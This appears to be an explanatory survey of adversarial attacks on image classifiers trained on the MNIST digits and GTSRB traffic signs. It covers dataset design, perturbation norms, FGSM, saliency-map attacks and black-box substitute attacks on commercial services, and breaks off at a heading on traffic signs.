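# Adversarial examples on the MNIST handwritten digits and the GTSRB traffic signs: what attacks on small image benchmarks have shown

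## The two datasets and the basic terms

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still give it the original label. Much of what researchers first learned about adversarial examples came from two collections of small images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of road signs. Their creators built them to compare ordinary classifiers on unaltered images, and several of their design choices affect how to interpret later attack results.

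### MNIST

The MNIST digits come from two sets of black-and-white scans from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one from Census Bureau employees and one from high-school students. NIST meant the employees' digits for training classifiers and the students' digits for testing them. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that the employees' digits are much cleaner and easier to recognise, so results depended on which set was used for training and which for testing. They therefore mixed the two sources in equal parts to make a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000, with no writer's digits in both. The first 5,000 test images are the cleaner ones, so researchers who attack only the first thousand to save time are using images from the easier half.

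LeCun and his co-authors shrank each digit to fit a 20×20 pixel box without changing its proportions, and the smoothing in this step turned pure black and white into shades of grey. They then placed the digit's centre of mass at the middle of a 28×28 grid, which leaves the border of the image nearly empty. Each MNIST image is therefore a list of 784 numbers. The files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, where 255 is ink, but attack papers generally rescale them to between 0 and 1, as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) does.

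MNIST is easy for ordinary classifiers. In LeCun and colleagues' list of results, a linear classifier, which does little more than add up weighted pixels, gets 12.0% of the test images wrong, or 8.4% if slanted digits are straightened first. Giving each test image the label of the most similar training images lowers the error to 5.0%. LeNet-5, a convolutional network (a neural network that passes small learned filters over the image) from 1998, reaches 0.95%, and a committee of 35 convolutional networks from 2012 reaches 0.23%, which is 23 images in 10,000. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. By 2012 it had reached 99.77% on MNIST, which left almost no room for improvement.

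### GTSRB and its relatives

The sign images started as video. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe about ten hours of it, which they recorded from a car on German roads, by day, in March, October and November 2010. As the car approaches a sign the camera catches it again and again, first small and coarse, later large and often blurred. The team dropped any sign with fewer than 30 images, dropped any class with fewer than nine signs, and took 30 evenly spaced frames of each sign that remained. That reduced 144,769 labelled images in 70 classes to 51,840 in 43. (The published files hold 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, which makes 51,839. One frame seems to have gone missing.)

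Each sign appears in 30 frames, so the 12,630 test images show only about 421 physical signs. The organisers kept all the frames of a sign on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a classifier could be tested on a sign from its training data, photographed a moment later and a few metres closer. If a researcher splits off a validation set from the training images at random, frames of the same sign can end up in both sets.

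The images range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page, and include a margin of background around the sign. Attack papers usually resize them to 32×32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers per image. The number of images per class also varies, and speed limit signs make up about a third of the total.

GTSRB began as a competition at a neural-network conference in 2011. More than 20 teams entered the online first stage, where the best entry scored 98.98%, as Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, report. For the final, the organisers also measured people. They divided the test set among 32 volunteers, and then had one person, the best of eight in a trial run, label all 12,630 images. Their 2012 paper gives these scores:

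| Classifier | Correct on the GTSRB test set |
|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% |
| Best single person | 99.22% |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% |
| One convolutional network | 98.31% |
| Random forest (500 decision trees voting) | 96.14% |
| Best linear classifier | 95.68% |

The committee beat the best person by only about 30 images, a result people often cite as a machine beating humans at reading signs. Stallkamp and colleagues report a significance test that favours the committee (p ≈ 0.014), but the test treats images as independent even though thirty frames of one sign are not. A single overexposed right-of-way sign accounts for more than 15% of the committee's errors. The volunteers were also looking at dark, blurry crops rather than at signs on a road. A later network on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results* page reaches 99.71%, so by this measure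 sign classification is about as close to solved as digit classification.

The abbreviation "GTSRD" can be a variant spelling of GTSRB, but it can also refer to a different dataset. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) uses it in its list of datasets for a related collection of 900 full road scenes, in which a program must first find the signs.

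Many of the attack papers also use an American set, the LISA Traffic Sign Dataset. Its UC San Diego page lists 7,855 labelled signs of 47 types on 6,610 video frames, some in colour and some in greyscale. Researchers often use only part of it. For example, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) uses only the 16 most common types, a total of 6,834 images at 32×32 pixels.

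### The formal definition

To a classifier an image is a list x of n numbers, where n is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a resized GTSRB sign. Write C(x) for the class that the classifier assigns and y for the correct label. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier gets right, so that C(x) = y, and looks for a perturbation δ, a list of n changes to add to x, such that

C(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and with every number in x + δ still between 0 and 1.

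Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the perturbation's size, and ε is the size limit, the largest value of ‖δ‖ the attacker may use. The condition on the range ensures the result is still an image.

Papernot and colleagues instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, with no limit fixed beforehand. The two versions of the problem are consistent. For example, if the smallest perturbation that works on a digit has size 0.08, an attack with a limit of 0.1 can succeed on it and an attack with a limit of 0.05 cannot. Searching for the smallest perturbation gives a distance for each image, while fixing the limit gives a yes or a no. The yes-or-no results are used to calculate robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still classifies correctly under a stated attack and size limit.

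Both versions are hard to solve because, as Papernot and colleagues point out, the problem is neither linear nor convex for a neural network. Most attacks therefore only approximate a solution, so an adversarial example may exist even when an attack fails to find one. If a network has a robust accuracy of 90% under one attack, its true robust accuracy is at most 90%, and a better attack may lower the measured figure.

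The formula also uses the size limit as a crude substitute for human judgement. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5, he can turn any image in either dataset into the same flat grey square, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. The classifier will get most of those squares wrong, but a person would too. A limit that large no longer tests whether the classifier fails on images that people can still recognise.

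All of this concerns a classifier that has already been trained. In a separate line of research, which uses both datasets, the attacker tampers with the training images to plant a hidden weakness. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) is an example.

### Measuring a perturbation

Papers in this field mostly use one of these measures for ‖δ‖:

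- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by however much.

(L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double it, but everyone calls it one. For colour images a paper also has to say whether it counts pixels or the three numbers inside each pixel.)

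An attacker could change every pixel of a 28×28 digit by 0.1, raising those that would stay at or below 1 and lowering the rest. The attacker could instead switch ten background pixels from 0 to 1.

| Change to the digit | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1 | √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8 | 784 |
| Ten pixels from 0 to 1 | 1 | √10 ≈ 3.2 | 10 |

The faint change to the whole image is ten times smaller than the ten dots by L∞ but 78 times larger by L0. By L2 the faint change is only slightly smaller, and it would be the larger of the two if the attacker had switched seven pixels instead of ten (√7 ≈ 2.6). So whether a perturbation is "small" depends on the norm, and a classifier that withstands one kind of small change may not withstand another. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows a faint change to every pixel but not a single full-strength dot. L∞ is therefore an odd choice for measuring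 a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot.

The meaning of a size limit also depends on the pixel scale, so limits from different papers are comparable only after conversion to the same scale. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) uses an L∞ limit of 8/255 on German signs, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. *DARTS* (2018), a study of altered road signs, keeps the GTSRB pixels between 0 and 1. Papernot and colleagues subtract the mean from their pixel values and divide by the standard deviation, after which a change of 0.3 is no longer 0.3 of the range from black to white.

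Papernot and colleagues remark that the same ε applies almost four times as much perturbation to a GTSRB image as to an MNIST image, because the GTSRB image has 3,072 numbers to change and the MNIST image has 784. This is true of the sum of the changes, but the L2 length only about doubles. Changing every number by 0.1 gives an L2 length of 2.8 for a digit and about 5.5 for a sign.

### What the attacker knows and wants

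In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With these, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel at once whether making it lighter or darker would push the classifier towards a mistake, and by roughly how much.

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and has to learn from its outputs, if there are any. Some classifiers return a probability for every class, so the attacker can see whether the correct class becomes less probable as the image changes. Others return only the label of the most probable class. Papernot and colleagues chose this label-only setting because real attackers more often have labels than probabilities. It is also harder, because most small changes to an image leave the label the same, and the attacker learns very little from those queries.

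Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack needs C(x + δ) = t for one wrong class t that the attacker picked in advance. For the same image and the same limit on δ, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted task is never harder. It may be much easier on traffic signs. Stallkamp and his co-authors found that most classifiers, and people too, mainly confuse speed limits with other speed limits and triangular danger signs with each other. An untargeted attack that gets a 60 sign classified as an 80 counts as much as one that gets a stop sign classified as a 60.

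Attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, has the same ambiguities, and papers also divide by different totals. Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) divide the number of examples classified as the attacker's chosen class by all the examples they generated. They warn that a rate of 0 under this definition does not measure accuracy. If a classifier reads every altered stop sign as "yield" when the attacker wanted "speed limit 45", the success rate is 0 even though every prediction is wrong. Untargeted rates can overstate an attack's effect. If a classifier already gets 5% of the clean images wrong and the paper divides by the whole test set, the success rate is about 5% before the attacker changes any pixels.

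An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another whose internals the attacker has never seen. This is called transfer, and a black-box attacker can exploit it by training or obtaining a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge of its weights, and sending the resulting examples to the target. Papernot and colleagues attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, meaning that two classifiers that have learned the same task switch from one label to another in roughly the same places. They measure transfer as the share of all the examples they crafted that the target misclassifies, whether or not the substitute also misclassified them.

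## The first attacks on digit classifiers, 2006 to 2015

Researchers were attacking classifiers well before anyone tried it on a deep neural network. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the first work to 2004 and calls the usual starting date of 2014 a misconception. Much of the early work concerned programs with real opponents, such as spam filters, which spammers evade by disguising telltale words or adding harmless ones. Researchers at first used handwritten digits as an illustration, because readers can see how the attacker changed the image.

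### Deleted pixels and pairs of digits

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, wanted classifiers that keep working when some inputs go missing, for instance when a few camera pixels die. Nobody can know in advance which inputs will be lost, so they planned for the worst case and described it as a game. One player chooses the classifier's weights. The other knows the weights and can set as many as K pixels of each image to zero, choosing those that do the most harm.

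The second player's best move against a linear classifier is easy to work out. The classifier multiplies each pixel xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the products, and the sign of the total determines which of two digits it predicts. If y is the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, pixel j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ towards it, so the worst deletion removes the K pixels with the largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis's training method, FDROP, optimizes the weights for performance after the worst deletion, whereas ordinary training optimizes them for performance on intact images.

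They tested FDROP on 12 pairs of digits that an ordinary linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes, misclassified more than 5% of the time. Each classifier had only 50 training images per digit. As the number of deleted pixels rose from 0 to 150, FDROP lost less accuracy than the SVM. But the experiment measured resistance to accidental damage rather than to an attack, because the test images lost pixels at random. Deleting 150 of 784 pixels this way removes on average only about 19% of the ink.

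Only a few sample pictures show the effect of worst-case pixel removal. In these, removing 50 well-chosen pixels makes a 5 look much like a 3 and an 8 look much like a 5. A person might well read the altered digits the same way, in which case the images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition.

In 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues; online copy dated 2017) again used pairs of digits, this time with a deliberate attacker. It considers classifiers that compute a score g(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. The attacker starts from an image with a positive score and takes small steps against the gradient to lower the score. If the image moves further from the original than a set distance, the attacker pulls it back to that distance. The attacker keeps lowering the score as far as this limit allows, even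 after the label changes, because a defender could catch an image that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

Following the gradient can produce images unlike any in the training data, and the score is unreliable on such images. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional second term, which they called mimicry, to favour images similar to known members of the other class.

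The paper's MNIST demonstration used a linear SVM trained on 100 images, and the goal was to get a 3 classified as a 7. The attack could change the pixels by a total of at most 5,000 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale, about the same as switching 20 background pixels to full ink. Each step used 10 levels, so 500 steps reached the limit. Without mimicry, the SVM misclassified an image that barely resembled a 7, while adding mimicry turned the image into a visible blend of a 3 and a 7. The paper calls this a toy example and reports no success rate for MNIST.

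Their measurements come from a different task, detecting malicious PDF files. A linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords to each. An attacker who could not see the SVM did nearly as well by training a substitute model on 100 files that the SVM had labelled. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but largely because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had no gradient to follow. The attack began to succeed when it also used mimicry, which changed malicious files to resemble benign ones.

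### The smallest change that works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know how little an attacker has to change. They picked a wrong label t and looked for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Because a label gives no hint of how close it is to changing, they replaced the condition on it with the network's loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss for label t is small when the network gives t a high probability. The new problem is to

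minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), again with every pixel between 0 and 1,

where the constant c sets how heavily distance counts. They solved it approximately with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows gradients and estimates curvature, and repeated the search with different values of c. (They write that they looked for the smallest c that works. A larger c penalises distance more, though, so the closest example should come from the largest c that still produces the label t.)

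The table gives the average distortion that brought each classifier's accuracy on the training images down to zero, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), converts this to the L2 length. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Classifier | Error on clean test images | Distortion per pixel | L2 length |
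|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Linear classifier on 400 learned features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The two networks made far fewer mistakes on clean images than the linear classifiers, yet they were about as easy to fool as the least robust of them. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed, but the resulting classifier got a fifth of the clean test images wrong. Szegedy and colleagues did not yet have MNIST results for convolutional networks.

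Random noise did far less damage than these perturbations. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, although it was larger than the average perturbation that fooled each network every time. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was 51%. An attacker has to change the image in a particular direction, which random noise almost never does.

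Szegedy and colleagues then tested each classifier on the examples made for the others. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the network with 200-unit layers, and the larger network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the smaller one. Both networks had 0% error on the same images before the attack, so all of these errors come from transfer. The linear classifier with heavy weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the smaller network's examples, but this is not evidence of transfer because it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

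They also found that adversarial examples transfer much more often between networks trained on the same data, but that shared data is not required. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and attacked the test images. With the smallest perturbations that worked on the original network, networks trained on the other half misclassified between 5.1% and 8.2% of the examples, compared with about 2% of unmodified images. The rate may be low because these examples barely cross the original network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is slightly different. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, transfer rose to between 96% and 98% for networks from the same half and between 22% and 50% for networks from different halves. Random noise of the same size gave error rates below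 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare but close to every point, though they said they did not understand how often such examples occur. They tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, an early form of adversarial training. A network with two layers of 100 units reached a clean test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method worked only when they also made adversarial versions of the signals inside the network. They reported its effect on clean accuracy but not on robustness.

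### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search was too slow to repeat throughout training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single formula.

Write J(x, y) for the loss on an image x with correct label y, and gᵢ for the entry of its gradient ∇ₓJ at pixel i. For a small perturbation,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄.

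The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible but may change each pixel by at most ε. The choice for one pixel does not affect the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately by taking δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The loss rises by about ε·(|g₁| + … + |g₇₈₄|). The attack uses only the sign of each gᵢ, because an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by the full ε, including those that matter little. It needs one gradient computation per image, and networks already compute gradients in training. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that, in practice, attackers then clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

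Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that such a crude step works because deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers. Researchers had previously guessed that the networks' extreme nonlinearity made them vulnerable.

Take a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄, and suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign, every change pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

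0.25 × 0.02 × 784 = 3.92.

A digit with 100 pixels of full ink and weights of this size has a score of at most 2, so the attack can easily outweigh the digit. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be only about 0.25 × 0.02 × 28 = 0.14. In general the aligned shift grows with the number of pixels n and the random one only with √n. (Whether images with more pixels are in fact easier to attack is a separate question.)

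The shift of 3.92 was calculated without clipping pixels to their valid range. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so they can move in only one direction. If positive and negative weights are equally common, clipping blocks about half the changes and reduces the shift to roughly 2, which is still 14 times the random shift before clipping.

The formula gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25. They then attacked several classifiers for all ten digits at the same ε. The main target was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

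| Classifier | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks together | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative network (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Combining twelve networks did not help, and neither did a generative network, which also models what the digits look like. The RBF network was the exception, and it supports the linear explanation. Its units respond only to inputs near a learned centre, so it does not behave like a linear classifier, and its confidence fell sharply when it was wrong. It is still a weak defence, because it got more than half the images wrong, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper networks of this type to fit the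 data well.

Goodfellow and colleagues did adversarial training by computing half of the training loss on clean images and half on FGSM versions of the same images, which they regenerated continually as the network changed. This reduced the maxout network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had a clean error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. Training with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection against FGSM, and the two kinds of noise tested left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

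The fall in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% is a large gain, measured against one single-step attack. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 82.1%. An attacker who repeats the gradient step can reduce accuracy further, which is why later defenders trained against iterated attacks. The network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

The linear explanation also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, it stayed misclassified over a wide, unbroken range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples are scattered points like the rational numbers. If the direction matters more than the exact point, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, one example should fool many of them. To test this, they compared the models' mistakes. When the maxout network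 and the linear classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that linear behaviour does not account for all of the transfer.

### Changing only a few pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed a targeted white-box attack that changes a few pixels completely, instead of changing almost every pixel a little as FGSM does. They described it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which predates the black-box study, and tested it on a convolutional network based on LeNet.

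The attacker first computes how each of the network's ten outputs responds to each of the 784 pixels, using derivatives. Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives just before the final step that turns outputs into probabilities, because that step distorts them. The attacker then ranks pixels in pairs. For each pair, let α be the combined effect on the target digit's output of brightening both pixels, and β the combined effect on the sum of the other nine outputs. A pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative, and the best pair has the largest α × |β|. Papernot and colleagues call this ranking an adversarial saliency map.

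The attack selects pixels in pairs because very few single pixels both raise the target class's output and lower the others. In the paper's example, one pixel raises the target by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, and a second lowers the others by 6 but also lowers the target by 0.5. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, which gives the pair a score of about 26.6, the product of the two changes.

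The attacker sets both pixels of the best pair to full ink, removes them from the list, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. The attack stops when the network outputs the target digit or the attacker has changed 14.5% of the pixels, which allows at most 56 pairs.

Papernot and colleagues ran this attack on 30,000 MNIST images, aiming each image once at each of the nine wrong digits, for 270,000 attempts. The network chose the target digit in 97.10% of them. The successful examples changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. These changes are small by L0 but not by the other norms. Their L∞ size is close to 1. If all 32 pixels went from 0 to 1, the L2 length would be 5.7, more than three times the average that Szegedy and colleagues needed against their smaller network.

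Images were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9, probably in part because this attack can only add ink and a 1 has very little. A version that erased ink succeeded in 64.7% of attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that erasing pixels removes information the network needs to reach any confident answer. A simpler explanation may be that most of an MNIST image is already blank, so there is much less ink to erase than blank space to fill.

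They recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether people could still read the digits. Participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The three groups they describe add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once.

| Images | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
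| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | not given | 71% |

The attack therefore lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points, while the network classified almost every altered image as the attacker's chosen digit. This supports calling most of these images adversarial examples, but not Papernot and colleagues' further claim that people cannot perceive the changes, because the researchers never asked participants whether an image looked altered. Thirty-two bright dots on a 28×28 digit are usually easy to see. A simple program could also detect them, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in the altered images than in the originals. Papernot and colleagues did not expect this check to be reliable in other settings.

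### Why MNIST became the default

By 2015 MNIST was the natural place to try a new attack, and researchers stated some of the reasons themselves. Biggio and colleagues wanted to show visually how their method changed an image, and they followed Globerson and Roweis in using pairs of digits. Papernot and colleagues chose LeNet because it was well studied and because newer networks relied on the same convolutional layers, and they saw no reason why the attack should fail on larger networks. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives a practical motive, which is that a bank could withdraw the wrong sum if the amount on a cheque were misread.

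MNIST's simple pixel scale also helped. Goodfellow and colleagues justify their limit of 0.25 by noting that each pixel roughly represents "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should handle changes that stay on one side of the halfway point. People can easily read the altered digits. A change of 0.25 to every pixel of a photograph would be much harder to defend as small.

According to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), norm-limited attacks on MNIST began as a toy task, chosen for its simplicity. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) adds that robustness on MNIST then became a standard benchmark, which gave new papers a reason to use it so that readers could compare results. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018)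 call MNIST one of the most common toy datasets in computer vision but still considered it far from solved for robustness. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) makes the same contrast between clean and attacked digits.

Two further reasons are inferences from the experiments. The first is that the attacks run quickly. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per example, so even their 270,000 attempts would take at most about 75 hours on one machine. The second is that near-perfect accuracy on clean images makes the results easy to interpret. When a network misclassifies 0.94% of clean images but 89.4% of altered ones, the attack must have caused almost all of the errors on the altered images.

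The same simplicity makes MNIST a doubtful guide to harder tasks, especially for defences. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* calls MNIST a typically poor choice for studying defences. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so rounding each one to 0 or 1 before classification removes most small L∞ perturbations, a method with no equivalent for colour photographs.

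## Attacks that see only labels, and the arrival of traffic signs, 2016 to 2017

Most of the attacks on digit classifiers used gradients, so the attacker needed the target's weights or a labelled dataset large enough to train a similar classifier. A company that sells predictions over the internet gives its customers neither. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker can succeed with a handful of images and the labels the target returns for them. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, its better-known title.

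### Training a substitute from the target's answers

An attacker who sees only labels cannot simply try every image, since 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each allow 256⁷⁸⁴ different images. The attacker therefore picks the queries carefully and uses the answers to train a substitute:

1. Collect a few typical images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task, for example a convolutional network for images.
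3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the collection, add the new images to it, and go back to step 3.

Papernot and colleagues call the fifth step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that the saliency-map attack also uses. If the target gave image x the label c, and F_c is the substitute's output for that class, the new image is

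x_new = x + λ·sign(∂F_c(x)/∂x).

Every pixel moves by λ, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where the target's labels should reveal most about its decision boundaries. (As printed, the formula raises the substitute's output for c. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, write the same step with the gradient of the loss, which usually points the opposite way, and describe it as identical to the fast gradient sign method.)

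The collection doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds, and each image requires one query. The revised paper gives a lower total of 2,000 queries for a substitute. Juuti and colleagues explain that an attacker can use fewer queries by labeling only a random sample of the new images and discarding the rest.

Papernot and colleagues mostly attacked the finished substitute with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), then sent the altered images to the target.

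### Digits on commercial services

The first target was a classifier on MetaMind, a start-up whose service trained networks automatically from a customer's data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images, and about 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy on images it had held back. The service did not disclose the network's design or weights.

They trained one substitute from 100 images in the MNIST test set, with 50 more for validation. They trained the other from 100 digits they wrote themselves on a laptop trackpad, to check that the attack did not depend on seed images from the same source as the target's training data. They then used each substitute in turn to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images.

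| | Seeds from the MNIST test set | Seeds written on a trackpad |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute's clean accuracy before augmentation | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| After three rounds | 74.86% | 36.87% |
| After six rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Altered digits that MetaMind misclassified, ε = 0.3 | 84.24% | 78.72% |

The trackpad substitute misclassified a third of ordinary digits, but its adversarial examples transferred almost as well as those from the more accurate substitute. An attacker can evidently use an inaccurate copy of the target as long as its gradients point toward changes that also fool the target.

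The attacker had little control over which wrong label an image received. At ε = 0.25, MetaMind classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and as ε increased it classified most digits of every kind as 4s or 8s. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the altered images may resemble an 8 in having many white pixels, which would be a cruder effect than moving each image precisely across the nearest decision boundary.

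In the revised paper, they also attacked MNIST classifiers trained through services from Amazon and Google, this time using logistic regression, a linear method, as the substitute. After 800 queries, the examples fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%, again at ε = 0.3. Two other findings make the Amazon result less surprising. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, trained their own MNIST classifier on Amazon's service and got a clean accuracy of 92.00%, close to that of the linear classifiers in LeCun and colleagues' list. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that linear classifiers fare badly against FGSM.

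### What affects transfer between digit classifiers

To avoid sending too many queries to MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues studied the attack in detail using their own convolutional network as the target. It had 99.50% clean accuracy on MNIST. They trained nine substitutes with different designs and crafted examples on each at ε = 0.4. The substitute with the same design as the target did best, with 75.74% of its examples also fooling the target. The rate was 61.17% to 65.95% for the five other convolutional substitutes and 43.48% to 54.45% for the three without convolutional layers. The researchers conclude that the substitute's design has a limited effect. Every design did work to some degree, but the best and worst were 32 percentage points apart.

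The transfer rate also depended heavily on the size limit. With the matching design, it was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5, a limit that would let an attacker replace every digit with a grey square. The headline rates at ε = 0.3 are therefore a poor guide to transfer with smaller perturbations.

The saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels a lot, transferred about as well as FGSM when the total change was similar. To transfer well, its examples had to go well past the substitute's decision boundary. The average transfer rate was 14.70% when the attack could change 7.14% of the pixels, and 55.53% when it could change 28.57%. The researchers therefore made the attack keep changing pixels up to the limit, even after the substitute's label had changed.

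They also attacked a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each digit the label of the most similar training image. Adversarial examples made with a neural substitute fooled it 27.3% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 56.7% at ε = 0.5. The attack therefore also works on a classifier that is not a neural network, though less often than on most of the networks.

Papernot and colleagues based their explanation for transfer on the FGSM formula, which produces the same perturbation for two networks if their gradients have the same sign at every pixel. They compared the signs for substitute and target over the 10,000 test digits, using a chi-square test of independence. The statistic was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the nine substitutes, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign patterns. Agreement was highest near the centre of the image, where the ink is.

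This is strong evidence that the gradients are related, but the size of the statistic does not predict transfer. The substitute with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score, 61,403, while only 61.17% of the examples from the highest-scoring substitute transferred. The researchers also observed that substitutes with poor transfer agreed with the target on fewer pixels, which fits their explanation better.

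### Why researchers turned to traffic signs

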